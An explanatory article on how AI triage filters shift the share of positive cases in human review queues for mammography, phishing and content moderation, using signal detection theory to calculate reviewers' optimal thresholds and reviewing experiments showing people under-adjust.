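# How human reviewers adjust their decision threshold when an automated filter changes the share of positive cases

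## Filtered review queues and the reviewer's threshold

In a filtered review queue, software clears or removes some cases and human reviewers judge the rest. The filter saves work, but it also changes the queue's base rate (or prevalence), which is the share of cases that are truly positive, meaning that they contain what the reviewers are looking for, such as a tumour, a scam or a forbidden post. When this share changes, reviewers should adjust how much evidence they require before calling a case positive, but experiments show that people usually adjust too little.

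Breast screening gives an idea of how much a filter can change the share of positive cases. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* used the mammograms of 99,489 participants in Norway's screening programme to estimate what would have happened if an AI system had cleared the low-risk ones. Screening had found cancer in 688 of these women, about 7 in every 1,000. Clearing every examination with an AI score of 1 to 7 would have removed 70,447 mammograms from the radiologists' list, including 21 with cancer. That would have left 667 cancers among 29,042 examinations, or 23 in every 1,000, more than three times the original rate. A more cautious filter that cleared only scores of 1 to 5 would have left about 15 in every 1,000, so the choice of cut-off determines the reviewers' base rate.

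Most organised screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read each mammogram, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Radiologists use the term "rule-out" device for software that removes mammograms unlikely to show cancer from their reading queue. Such software is attractive because more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*.

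Security teams already use such a filter. Employees report suspicious emails, and analysts check the reports for phishing. In most organisations, more than 90% of the reports are false alarms, according to *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog. Microsoft's AI agent closes false alarms before they reach an analyst. Suppose that 80 of every 1,000 reports are real phishing, and that the agent closes nine in ten of the harmless reports and none of the real ones. The analysts then receive 80 phishing messages and 92 harmless ones, so their base rate rises from 8% to 47%.

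Filters can also lower the base rate. Spam and phishing filters block most malicious messages before delivery, so phishing is rare among the messages employees review in their inboxes. In content moderation, automatically deleting blatant violations lowers the share of positives in the moderators' queue, while automatically dismissing baseless user complaints raises it.

The same AI system can raise or lower the base rate among the cases left for reviewers, depending on which cases it removes. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* covers 7,789 cancers, including those diagnosed between screenings, or 0.77% of the examinations. The 3% of examinations that the system scored as most suspicious contained 5,215 of these cancers. If a programme sent that 3% straight to follow-up tests, the base rate among the examinations left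 for radiologists would fall to 0.26%. If it instead cleared the 70% scored as least suspicious, the base rate would rise to 2.3%. Doing both would leave the base rate at about 0.7%, assuming that no examination falls in both groups, but would remove the easiest positive and negative cases.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is the standard way to describe how a reviewer handles uncertain evidence. Psychologists and statisticians gave it its modern form in the 1950s, but Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the central idea to Gustav Fechner's nineteenth-century studies of how people compare weights. A person who lifts an 18-gram weight and a 20-gram weight many times will sometimes feel that the lighter one is heavier. Fechner explained that the sensation itself varies at random from one lift to the next, so the person reports what they really felt even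 when they judge the weights wrongly.

Each case in a queue gives the reviewer an impression of some strength, such as how much a shadow looks like a tumour or an email looks like a fraud. Positive cases give stronger impressions on average, but impressions vary among both positives and negatives. A graph of how often each strength occurs would show two overlapping bell curves, with negatives centred on the left and positives on the right. Where the curves overlap, an impression could come from either kind of case, so even the most careful reviewer will get some wrong.

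The reviewer therefore needs a cut-off, which the theory calls the criterion, and answers "positive" for impressions above it and "negative" for those below it. If the case is positive, a "positive" answer is a hit and a "negative" answer is a miss. If the case is negative, a "positive" answer is a false alarm and a "negative" answer is a correct rejection. The hit rate, which is the share of positive cases that the reviewer calls positive, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of negative cases that the reviewer calls positive, together summarise all four outcomes.

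Moving the criterion to the right lowers both the hit and false-alarm rates, and moving it to the left raises both. Getting more hits and fewer false alarms at once requires reducing the overlap between the curves, for instance with better images or training. The theory therefore uses separate measures for the distance between the curves and the position of the criterion. The distance between their centres in standard deviations, called d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"), shows how well the reviewer can tell positives from negatives. The position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the curves is called c. At c = 0 the reviewer favours neither answer. A positive c means the reviewer requires stronger evidence than at the midpoint to call a case positive, and a negative c means weaker evidence is enough.

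Both come straight from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the area under the curve lies below the centre, so z(0.50) is 0, while z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Excel calculates z with the function NORMSINV, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list the equivalent commands for several statistics packages. They warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning, so an auditor comparing figures from two sources should first check that both use the same sign.

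### More misses with no loss of ability

A hypothetical reviewer checks emails for phishing before and after the company installs a filter that blocks much of the phishing before it reaches the reviewer. Someone later determines whether each message was phishing.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing messages in the queue | 200 | 100 |
| Hits | 168 | 69 |
| Misses | 32 | 31 |
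| Harmless messages in the queue | 200 | 900 |
| False alarms | 32 | 63 |
| Correct rejections | 168 | 837 |
| Hit rate | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| d′ | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| c | 0.00 | 0.49 |

Before the filter, z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.16) is −0.99. Their difference, d′, is 1.99, and c is 0 because the two z-scores sum to zero. After the filter, z(0.69) is 0.50 and z(0.07) is −1.48, so d′ is 1.97 and c is 0.49. Both d′ values are calculated from unrounded z-scores.

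The reviewer used to miss 16% of the phishing and now misses 31%. The reviewer still separates phishing from harmless mail about as well as before, since d′ has hardly changed, but now needs more evidence to flag a message. That is also why the false-alarm rate has fallen by more than half. A manager who looked only at misses would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become careless or tired. Overall accuracy would wrongly suggest that the reviewer had improved. It rose from 84% to 91% because most of the queue is now harmless and the reviewer passes a larger share of the harmless mail.

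The right remedy depends on whether reviewers have changed their criterion or their ability to tell positive cases from negative ones. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in the criterion, and factories have adopted remedies that would fail if the inspectors were instead losing their ability to tell good items from faulty ones. Real reviewers also show the pattern in the table. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports that the share of cancers radiologists missed was more than twice as high when cancer was rare as when half the cases had it, while their false alarms fell somewhat. Wolfe attributes such effects largely to the criterion, but writes that this is "not the whole story".

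The invented example simplifies a working queue by assuming that the phishing that gets past the filter is as easy to recognise as the phishing that arrived before the filter was added. A filter that blocks the crude attempts will leave the subtle ones, so d′ can fall at the same time as the criterion moves.

The measure d′ is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal (bell-shaped in the standard way) and equally wide. Confidence ratings can test this, which yes-or-no answers cannot, because each step on the rating scale acts as a separate criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov work through made-up ratings from one person in which the curves have different widths, and d′ ranges from 0.84 to 1.86 depending on which step serves as the cut-off. An auditor who sees a modest drop in d′ after a large shift in the criterion should therefore be slow to attribute it to the reviewer's ability.

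A reviewer who catches all 12 positives in a small sample has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. This will happen often in queues where positives are rare. One common correction is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of positives and negatives, before calculating the rates.

### Strict, lenient and under-shift

Researchers use "conservative" in two ways that can contradict each other. Stanislaw and Todorov call a criterion conservative when it is high, which makes the reviewer reluctant to say "positive", and liberal when it is low. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, use "conservatism" for a criterion that lies between the neutral point and the best criterion, whether the best one is above or below neutral. The best criterion is the one with the lowest expected cost, given the base rate, the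 costs of the two kinds of error and d′.

In an experiment that Locke and Robinson reanalysed, volunteers had to say whether a tone was high or low, and a correct "high" earned four times as much as a correct "low". The best strategy was therefore to say "high" on fairly weak evidence, with a criterion of about −0.4. Volunteers without symptoms of anxiety or depression averaged −0.13. They leaned towards "high", which makes them liberal in the first sense, but less than they should have, which makes them conservative in the second.

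The terms "strict", "lenient" and "under-shift" avoid the clash. A reviewer with a strict criterion needs strong evidence to say "positive", and one with a lenient criterion needs little. A reviewer under-shifts by moving the criterion in the right direction but not far enough. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion for the phishing reviewer's new queue is about 1.1. The reviewer moved from 0 to 0.49, which was stricter but still an under-shift. If a filter had instead made nine in ten messages phishing, the best criterion would have been about −1.1, and a reviewer who moved from 0 to −0.49 would have become more lenient but also under-shifted.

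A reviewer who under-shifts starts from the old criterion, which need not be neutral. Cancer is rare among screening mammograms both before and after a filter clears the obvious negatives. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion is strict in both queues, but less strict in the second. A radiologist who starts at the best criterion for the old queue and moves only part of the way to the best one for the new queue will be too strict. This is not conservatism by Locke and Robinson's definition, because the radiologist's criterion is farther from neutral than the best one, rather than between the two.

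"Sensitivity" also needs care because, as Wolfe points out, psychologists usually mean d′ by it, while doctors mean the hit rate. In the phishing example, the hit rate fell from 84% to 69%, but d′ did not change.

Anyone who switches on or audits a filter therefore has to work out where the criterion should be in the new queue and how far reviewers are likely to move towards it unaided. They can calculate the first but have to estimate the second from experiments. Once the filter is running, only hits and false alarms on cases with known answers can confirm that estimate. If reviewers have not moved far enough, training, feedback or a change to the queue has to make up the difference.

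## Calculating the new share of positives and the best threshold for it

Suppose 100,000 cases arrive and 1% are positive. A filter sends 90% of the positives and 5% of the negatives to human reviewers and clears the rest. The reviewers then receive 900 of the 1,000 positives and 4,950 of the 99,000 negatives, so 15.4% of their 5,850 cases are positive. The filter has removed 94% of the cases and made positives about 15 times as common among those that remain. It has also cleared 100 positives, which reviewers cannot catch at any threshold.

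Odds give the same answer with less arithmetic. Before the filter, there is 1 positive for every 99 negatives. The filter sends 90% of the positives and 5% of the negatives to the queue, so it multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, which is called its likelihood ratio. The new odds are 18 to 99, or 2 to 11, so positives make up 2 out of every 13 cases in the queue, or 15.4%.

An operator who knows the filter's two pass rates can therefore work out the queue's base rate for any incoming stream. If positives rose from 1% to 3% of arrivals, the filter would change the odds from 3:97 to 54:97, and 36% of the queue would be positive. This only works while the pass rates stay the same, and they may change if the filter detects the new positives less reliably.

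A filter raises the base rate if its likelihood ratio is above 1 and lowers it if the ratio is below 1. A filter that picked cases at random would have a ratio of 1, so it would give reviewers no reason to change their threshold, however much work it saved.

### The best criterion for a given base rate

A reviewer who wants to minimize expected harm should call a case positive whenever calling it negative would do more harm on average. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the reviewer should call a case positive when it is more likely positive than not. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should call a case positive when it has more than a 1 in 21 chance of being positive.

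That chance depends on the base rate and on the impression the case makes. The odds that a case is positive are the base-rate odds multiplied by how many times more common its impression is among positives than among negatives. When both curves are normal and equally wide, this multiplier is e^(d′x) for an impression x standard deviations above the midpoint between them. With a d′ of 2, an impression at the midpoint is equally common among positives and negatives, and an impression one standard deviation higher is e², or 7.4, times as common among positives. The best criterion is the point where the resulting odds equal the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Solving for that point gives

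c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of false alarm / cost of miss)] / d′

where p is the base rate. Locke and Robinson give the same formula with payoffs in place of costs. In their version the cost of a miss is the difference in value between a hit and a miss, and the cost of a false alarm is the difference between a correct rejection and a false alarm. A false alarm in breast screening, for instance, costs whatever the extra tests and worry add to an ordinary all-clear.

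For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the running example gives these criteria:

| | All cases (1% positive) | Queue (15.4% positive) |
|---|---|---|
| A miss costs the same as a false alarm | 2.30 | 0.85 |
| A miss costs 20 times as much | 0.80 | −0.65 |

The top left value is ln(99) ÷ 2, and the one beside it is ln(5.5) ÷ 2, because the queue has 5.5 negatives for every positive. In the bottom row, the number inside the logarithm is divided by 20.

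A reviewer who used the extremely strict criterion of 2.30 on the unfiltered stream would catch only 10% of the positives and flag about 1 in 2,000 negatives. This is still the best criterion if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, because when only 1 case in 100 is positive, most cases that look fairly suspicious are negative, and flagging them would add more errors than it removed. Most organisations that search for rare things think a miss is worse, so the bottom row is closer to most real queues. At a criterion of −0.65, the reviewer catches 855 of the 900 positives in the queue and also flags about 1,790 of the 4,950 negatives.

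### Why the costs and the old base rate cancel

Both rows of the table fall by the same amount, 1.45. The cost ratio appears in the formula before and after the filter, so it disappears when one criterion is subtracted from the other. The old base rate disappears too, because the filter multiplies the odds by 18 wherever they start. What remains is

best shift in c = −ln(filter's likelihood ratio) / d′

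which here is −2.89 ÷ 2, or −1.45.

Whoever runs the queue can work out how far a new filter should move the threshold without deciding how many false alarms one missed cancer or one missed fraud is worth. The new threshold will be right only if the old one was. Reviewers who were too strict by 0.3 before the filter will still be too strict by 0.3 after shifting by the correct amount, and correcting that error does require weighing misses against false alarms.

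In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) studied people who judge every case with the help of a device that either gives an alert or stays silent. These people need two criteria, a lenient one after an alert and a strict one after silence. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the person and the device each have a d′ of 1, half the cases are positive, and a false alarm counts half as much as a miss. The best criterion is −0.69 without the device, −1.32 after an alert and 0.31 after silence. Citing a 1977 experiment on visual search, they note that the best difference between the two criteria depends only on how well the device separates positives from negatives, not on how much each type of error counts.

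A filtered queue contains only cases with an alert, so the reviewer needs only the threshold for those cases. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derives this threshold by replacing the base rate in the formula with the probability that a case is positive given the system's output.

Meyer and Kuchar also write that the shift does not depend on the person's own d′. That is true on the scale they use, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at the threshold, which equals c multiplied by d′. But the shift in c is larger for reviewers who are worse at telling positives from negatives, because they have less evidence of their own to weigh against the base rate.

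| Filter's likelihood ratio | Best shift if d′ = 1 | Best shift if d′ = 2 | Best shift if d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2.30 | +1.15 | +0.77 |
| 0.33 | +1.10 | +0.55 | +0.37 |
| 3 | −1.10 | −0.55 | −0.37 |
| 10 | −2.30 | −1.15 | −0.77 |
| 18 | −2.89 | −1.45 | −0.96 |

The correct shift in c therefore depends on each team member's ability. If the newest member has a d′ of 1 and the most experienced has a d′ of 3, the newest should shift c three times as far.

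### A filter that makes positives rarer

Suppose users report 100,000 posts to a platform and 20% of them break its rules. Software deletes 75% of the violating posts and 0.5% of the permitted ones. Moderators receive the remaining 5,000 violating posts and 79,600 permitted ones, so the base rate falls from 20% to 5.9%. The filter's likelihood ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.25. With a d′ of 2, the best shift in the criterion is +0.69, which makes it stricter.

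If leaving up a violating post is four times as bad as removing a permitted one, the best criterion moves from 0 to 0.69. The moderators' hit rate should then fall from 84% to 62%, and their false-alarm rate from 16% to 4.5%. With this weighting, moderators who kept their old hit rate would remove too many permitted posts.

### The figures for a real mammography filter

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* provides the counts needed for this calculation on real cases. Bernstein and three colleagues took 114,229 screening mammograms from one institution, 864 of them from women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. They scored each mammogram with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of cancer over the next year, and calculated what would have happened if the software had cleared every mammogram with a score of 0.20 or less.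 Radiologists would have read the remaining 29,009 mammograms, including 641 with cancer.

The filter would have passed 74.2% of the cancers and 25.0% of the other mammograms to reviewers, so its likelihood ratio is 2.96. The base rate rises from 0.76% to 2.2%. This change is much smaller than in the running example, even though both filters remove about three-quarters of the cases, so the share of cases a filter removes is a poor guide to how far reviewers should move their threshold.

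To turn the likelihood ratio into a shift in the criterion, an auditor needs the radiologists' d′. When the radiologists read all the mammograms in the ordinary way, they recalled 716 of the 864 women with cancer for further tests, and 9,176 of the 113,365 without it. This gives a d′ of 2.35 and a criterion (c) of 0.22. The best shift would be −1.09 ÷ 2.35, or −0.46, which would take the criterion from 0.22 to −0.24.

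Because of the cancellation, we don't need to estimate how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary recall. We can also use the formula to infer that ratio from the radiologists' criterion. At the original base rate, 0.22 is the best criterion only if a missed cancer is about 77 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. If the true ratio is 20 or 200, their criterion needed changing before any filter was introduced.

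The study also tested a more cautious cut-off, clearing only mammograms that scored 0.05 or less. That would have left 73,102 mammograms with 815 cancers, a base rate of 1.1%. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.48 and the best shift becomes −0.17. A programme that changes its filter's cut-off therefore also changes the threshold its radiologists should use.

All these shifts apply equally to every case in the queue, which is reasonable only if reviewers do not see the filter's scores. The 1,321 mammograms that scored from just above 0.20 to 0.21 included 9 cancers, or 0.7%, slightly below the rate in the whole stream. Among the 12,218 that scored above 0.39, the rate was 4.0%. Reviewers who can see the scores should require stronger evidence to call a low-scoring case positive than a high-scoring one, and should calculate their threshold using the likelihood ratio for each score instead of the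 queue's average.

### When the filter and the reviewer share evidence

The calculation so far assumes that, among cases of the same true class, the filter's verdict is independent of the reviewer's impression of the case. Meyer and Kuchar list this among their assumptions and warn that in practice the filter and the reviewer often receive correlated information. According to *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), human and model errors are most plausibly independent on easy cases, where people make occasional slips. Independence fails when both have trouble with the same groups of cases or the same visual artefacts. For example, a harmless shadow that the software mistakes for a tumour may well mislead the radiologist too.

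Such overlap changes the best cut-off a great deal. In the running example, the reviewer's impressions can be placed on a fixed scale, with negatives centred on 0 and positives on 2. Criteria are measured from the midpoint, 1, so the best criteria at equal costs, 2.30 and 0.85, become cut-offs of 3.30 and 1.85. If the filter's evidence is also normal and has a correlation of 0.5 with the reviewer's within each class, the best cut-off moves only from 3.30 to about 2.85, instead of to 1.85.

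The reason is that the reviewer already has most of the information that the filter used, so learning that a case near the threshold passed the filter now adds less. The filter passes 5% of negatives on average, but 40% of those that look bad enough to reach 2.85 on the reviewer's scale. It passes 98% of positives at the same point. Passing the filter therefore multiplies the odds that a case near the threshold is positive by about 2.4 instead of 18.

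| Correlation within each class | Best cut-off, equal costs | Best cut-off, miss costs 20 times as much | d′ in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3.30 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1.85 | 0.35 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 2.85 | 0.49 | 1.15 |

The costs no longer cancel, so the shift in the best threshold depends on them. With a correlation of 0.5, the threshold moves by 0.45 at equal costs and by 1.31 when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The overlap matters less for a lenient reviewer, whose threshold lies among ordinary-looking cases. The filter passes only about 5% of negatives that score 0.49 on the reviewer's scale, which is close to its average for all negatives.

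In the last column of the table, the reviewer performs worse even though their skill hasn't changed. The few negatives that get through the filter mostly look suspicious to the reviewer too, so the average impression they make rises from 0 to 1.03. Most of the positives get through, so their average rises only from 2 to 2.10, and the two curves end up closer together. A filter that removes positives also lowers d′, because the positives it leaves are the subtle ones. If the moderators' evidence had a correlation of 0.5 with the deletion software's, their d′ would fall from 2 to about 1.4.

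Applying the full likelihood ratio to overlapping evidence counts the shared part twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can be bad enough that people decide better without the AI's advice. In the running example, if both kinds of error count equally and the correlation is 0.5, a reviewer who leaves the cut-off at 3.30 makes about 830 errors in the queue. Moving it to 2.85 reduces errors only slightly, to about 810, but moving it to 1.85, the value the simple formula gives, raises them to about 1,240.

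In such a queue, a reviewer who moved the threshold from 3.30 to 2.85 would be exactly right, but an auditor could easily mistake this for severe under-shift because it is less than a third of the shift that the simple formula gives. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, found something similar in a model of people who take advice from an AI, where giving the advice too little weight can protect people who do not notice how much of it they already knew.

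Kong and colleagues estimated how much evidence people and software share, using an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with help from one of two language models. The share of the AI's evidence that the person already had was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. It was about 0.20 for mathematics questions and almost zero for moral reasoning. These figures are low, but a quiz is a poor stand-in for a review queue, where the filter and the reviewer often look at the same image or message.

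Making the filter more capable does not necessarily reduce the overlap. In the model Amin and colleagues use, an AI that improves by drawing more evidence from the same pool still shares about the same proportion of its evidence with the person. A filter that uses information the reviewers cannot see, such as an account's payment history, is more likely to add independent evidence than one that analyzes the same photograph more accurately.

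### Testing for overlap before switching the filter on

An operator can check for shared evidence by running the filter silently on cases that reviewers have already judged and whose true labels are known. The operator then compares reviewers' hit rates on the positives that the filter would pass and on those it would clear, and compares false-alarm rates on the negatives in the same way. If the evidence is independent, the two rates in each comparison should match. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two medical tests overlap, the second detects a larger share of the true cases that the first flagged than of those it missed. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* also treats independence as something to test before combining results.

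The counts below come from Bernstein and colleagues. Their radiologists read every mammogram without a filter, so the columns differ only because of which cases Mirai would have selected.

| | All mammograms | Kept for radiologists | Cleared by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers / mammograms | 864 / 114,229 | 641 / 29,009 | 223 / 85,220 |
| Base rate | 0.76% | 2.21% | 0.26% |
| Hit rate | 83% | 90% | 63% |
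| False-alarm rate | 8.1% | 11.9% | 6.8% |
| d′ | 2.35 | 2.45 | 1.83 |
| c | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.58 |

The radiologists' evidence clearly overlaps with Mirai's. Radiologists recalled 90% of the women with cancer whom Mirai would have kept for review, but only 63% of those it would have cleared. They also recalled healthy women more often when Mirai gave them a high score. If both kinds of evidence are normally distributed, these counts imply a correlation between them of about 0.5 among women with cancer and 0.2 among women without.

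The radiologists' d′ is slightly higher in the filtered queue than in the whole stream, whereas in the running example it falls. The difference arises because the correlation is weaker among healthy women than among women with cancer. Selection by Mirai leaves mostly cancers that radiologists find easy, but it concentrates confusing negatives less strongly.

The value of c also falls from 0.22 to −0.04, although no radiologist changed their threshold. It falls because the filter moved the midpoint from which c is measured. An auditor who compared c before and after such a filter would wrongly conclude that the radiologists had moved their threshold by 0.26.

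The best-criterion formula still gives a good approximation inside the queue if its inputs also come from the queue. With 44 negatives for each cancer, a d′ of 2.45 and the same cost ratio of 77, the best criterion is −0.23. The radiologists would start from −0.04, so they would need to move by 0.19 rather than the 0.46 from the simple calculation. If the curves in the queue are roughly normal and equally wide, this smaller move would catch about 19 of the 66 cancers that radiologists missed among the mammograms kept for them, but it would also cause about 1,170 more unnecessary recalls.

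Those 19 cancers bear on whether the filter is safe, because it would clear 141 cancers that radiologists caught in ordinary reading. Bernstein and colleagues consider how far better reading of the remaining mammograms might offset these losses. As an illustration, they suppose that radiologists would catch 30% of the cancers in the queue that they used to miss, but they stress that nobody knows the true figure. A perfect adjustment of the threshold would catch about 29%, so reaching 30% would take roughly the full benefit of adjusting it, unless radiologists also became better at telling cancers from harmless tissue.

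An operator with no suitable past cases has to guess the correlation. For repeated medical tests, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* recommends trying low, moderate and high correlations when there are no data, and describes positive correlation as more plausible than independence. In the running example, this would put the target between 1.85 and 2.85 if misses and false alarms are equally bad, a range wide enough to justify a silent trial. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the range is only 0.35 to 0.49 and the simple formula is good enough.

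### Choosing the filter's cut-off together with the reviewer's

A filter followed by a reviewer is a two-stage detector. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed such systems in factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts a human operator who then examines the data. They treated the monitor and the operator as noisy channels with partly correlated information. Designers usually set the monitor to the threshold that would be best if it worked alone, and Sorkin and Woods showed that this does not give the best performance for the whole system.

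The same is true in the running example if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and the evidence is independent. If the filter decided every case alone, its best setting would flag 82% of positives and 2.2% of negatives. When a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and the best criterion checks the flagged cases, the system's errors are together as bad as about 5,070 false alarms. The example's more lenient setting, which flags 90% of positives and 5% of negatives, would be worse for the filter alone but lowers that total to about 4,690. This is because a reviewer can reject the filter's false alarms but cannot recover positives it has cleared. With the lenient setting, reviewers receive 5,850 cases instead of about 3,020.

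A filter can be too lenient. Sorkin and Woods also found, according to Wickens and Colcombe's summary in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, that a person with an automatic monitor may outperform the person alone only when the monitor gives fairly few false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe themselves studied pilots with an imperfect collision alert. Pilots have other work to do and may start ignoring an alarm that is usually wrong. Reviewers whose whole job is the queue cannot ignore flagged cases in the same way, but their time is limited.

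Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested how shared evidence affects people working with an automatic alarm. Participants monitored a system for abnormal states with the alarm's help while also doing a tracking task. The information available to the participant and the alarm was independent, partly independent or dependent. The more dependent it was, the worse the two together distinguished abnormal states from normal ones. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially with dependent information, which Elvers and Elrif thought was probably more typical of real life. The alarm advised on cases that participants could also see, so the experiment supports the general point about overlapping evidence but does not measure the effect of a filter that hides cases.

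### When the threshold should stay where it is

These calculations apply to reviewers who are unsure about the facts. Suppose a company requires a receipt for any expense claim above €500, and a filter clears most of the claims that comply. A €480 claim without a receipt is still within the rules, no matter how many other claims in the queue break them. The reviewer can see the amount and knows the limit, so the base rate adds no information. In the formula, perfectly visible facts correspond to a very large d′, and dividing by it makes the best shift almost zero.

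If the receipt is too blurred to tell €480 from €580, the base rate does matter, because the higher reading is more likely to be correct in a queue where most claims break the rule. The limit is €500 in both queues, and the filter changes only how much evidence the reviewer should need to conclude that a claim exceeds it.

A change in threshold is easy to confuse with a change in definition because both can alter which cases people call positive. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, argue that what counts as ripe may reasonably depend on the other fruit in view, but what counts as a felony, a field goal or a tumour should not depend on the other cases. They found that people widen such categories as examples become rarer. A radiologist should use the same definition of a tumour in every queue, but the amount of suspicion that justifies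 a recall can change with the base rate, because a mammogram seldom shows for certain whether a tumour is there.

Some rules leave the boundary unclear. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked people whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. Participants could see each dot clearly, but those who received no feedback could decide for themselves where blue began. A moderator judging whether an insult is "severe" is in much the same position. Until someone decides which insults count, the queue has no definite base rate to put into the formula, so there is no best threshold.

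Many decisions involve both an uncertain fact and a question about the rule. In a harassment report, reviewers may not know whether two accounts belong to the same person. If a filter makes harassment more common in the queue, they have good reason to accept weaker evidence that the accounts do. But whether three unwanted messages amount to harassment depends on the rule, and the answer should be the same before and after the filter. One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether more information about the case would settle the matter. If two careful reviewers would still disagree after seeing everything, they need a clearer rule. Moving the threshold instead would change the policy without anyone having decided to change it.

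## Estimating how far reviewers will move on their own

In the running example, the best criterion falls by 1.45 when the operator switches on the filter. Reviewers will probably lower their criterion too, but not by enough. In experiments that compare people's criterion with the best one, people's shifts range from almost none of the best shift to nearly 80% of it. An operator who needs a single figure for planning could assume half the best shift, then check how the queue would perform if reviewers moved a quarter or three-quarters of the way.

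Half may be optimistic for a queue where nobody announces the new base rate. The experiments that give usable fractions all stated it.

### Experiments that state the base rate

Early researchers usually described the criterion with β, which is how many times more common an impression at the cut-off is among positives than among negatives. The natural logarithm of β equals c multiplied by d′. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best β is 1 when half the cases are positive and 3 when a quarter are. Green and Swets's 1966 textbook on signal detection reported that people's β moves less than it should, and this became known as "sluggish beta".

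Healy and Kubovy (1977), in *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision*, removed perception from the problem by showing students five-digit numbers. Each number was a height in tenths of a millimetre (17,200 meant 1.72 metres), and students judged whether it belonged to a man or a woman. The men were taller on average, but the two groups overlapped. Before each block of 40 heights, the computer announced the mix, either 20 men and 20 women or 10 men and 30 women, then quizzed the student until they typed the right figures. It also gave the correct answer after every response.

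Even under these conditions, the 12 students shifted their threshold only a little. Their average β was 1.26 when half the heights were men's and 1.65 when a quarter were. Measured in log β, which is proportional to c for a given d′, this is 25% of the optimal shift.

In a second experiment, Healy and Kubovy gave one group heights that were fairly easy to tell apart and another group heights that overlapped heavily. Over the session, both groups averaged about 15% of the best shift. Both shifted further with practice, and by the last block at each base rate the group with the easier heights had reached 47% and the other group 32%. The easier group had at first shifted in the wrong direction. With 12 people in each group, these fractions are imprecise, and the easier group's average shift was not statistically significant.

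Other students saw the same kind of numbers but had to say whether each one had appeared in a list they had just studied. They did not move their criterion in the first experiment, and moved it by only 6% of the best shift in the second. Healy and Kubovy had expected this from an earlier memory study by Healy and Jones, in which people rated their certainty on a four-point scale. Those people kept the four levels apart, so they could hold several cut-offs at once, but they did not reliably move most of them when the base rate changed.

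Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, found bigger shifts in a much larger experiment. They showed 319 online participants two squares for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and asked which held more. On some trials, participants were told that one side was three times more likely to be correct. In other conditions, they were told that a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. The best shift is the same in both cases, because each change triples the expected points from choosing that side relative to the other.

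People responded far more to the stated likelihood than to the rewards. When a message before the dots favoured the left side, the median criterion was 0.58 and the median best criterion was 0.76, so people moved about 76% of the way to the best criterion. Across both sides, and whether the message came before or after the dots, they moved 70% to 79% of the way. For rewards, they moved only 28% to 41%. Zheng and colleagues note that many earlier studies also found smaller shifts for rewards than for base rates.

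| Experiment | What changed | Feedback on each answer | Share of the best shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healy and Kubovy, heights, first experiment | Base rate | Yes | 25% |
| Healy and Kubovy, easier heights | Base rate | Yes | 14% on average, 47% in the last blocks |
| Healy and Kubovy, harder heights | Base rate | Yes | 15% on average, 32% in the last blocks |
| Healy and Kubovy, memory for numbers | Base rate | Yes | 0% and 6% |
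| Zheng and colleagues, dots | Base rate | No | 70–79% |
| Zheng and colleagues, dots | Reward | No | 28–41% |

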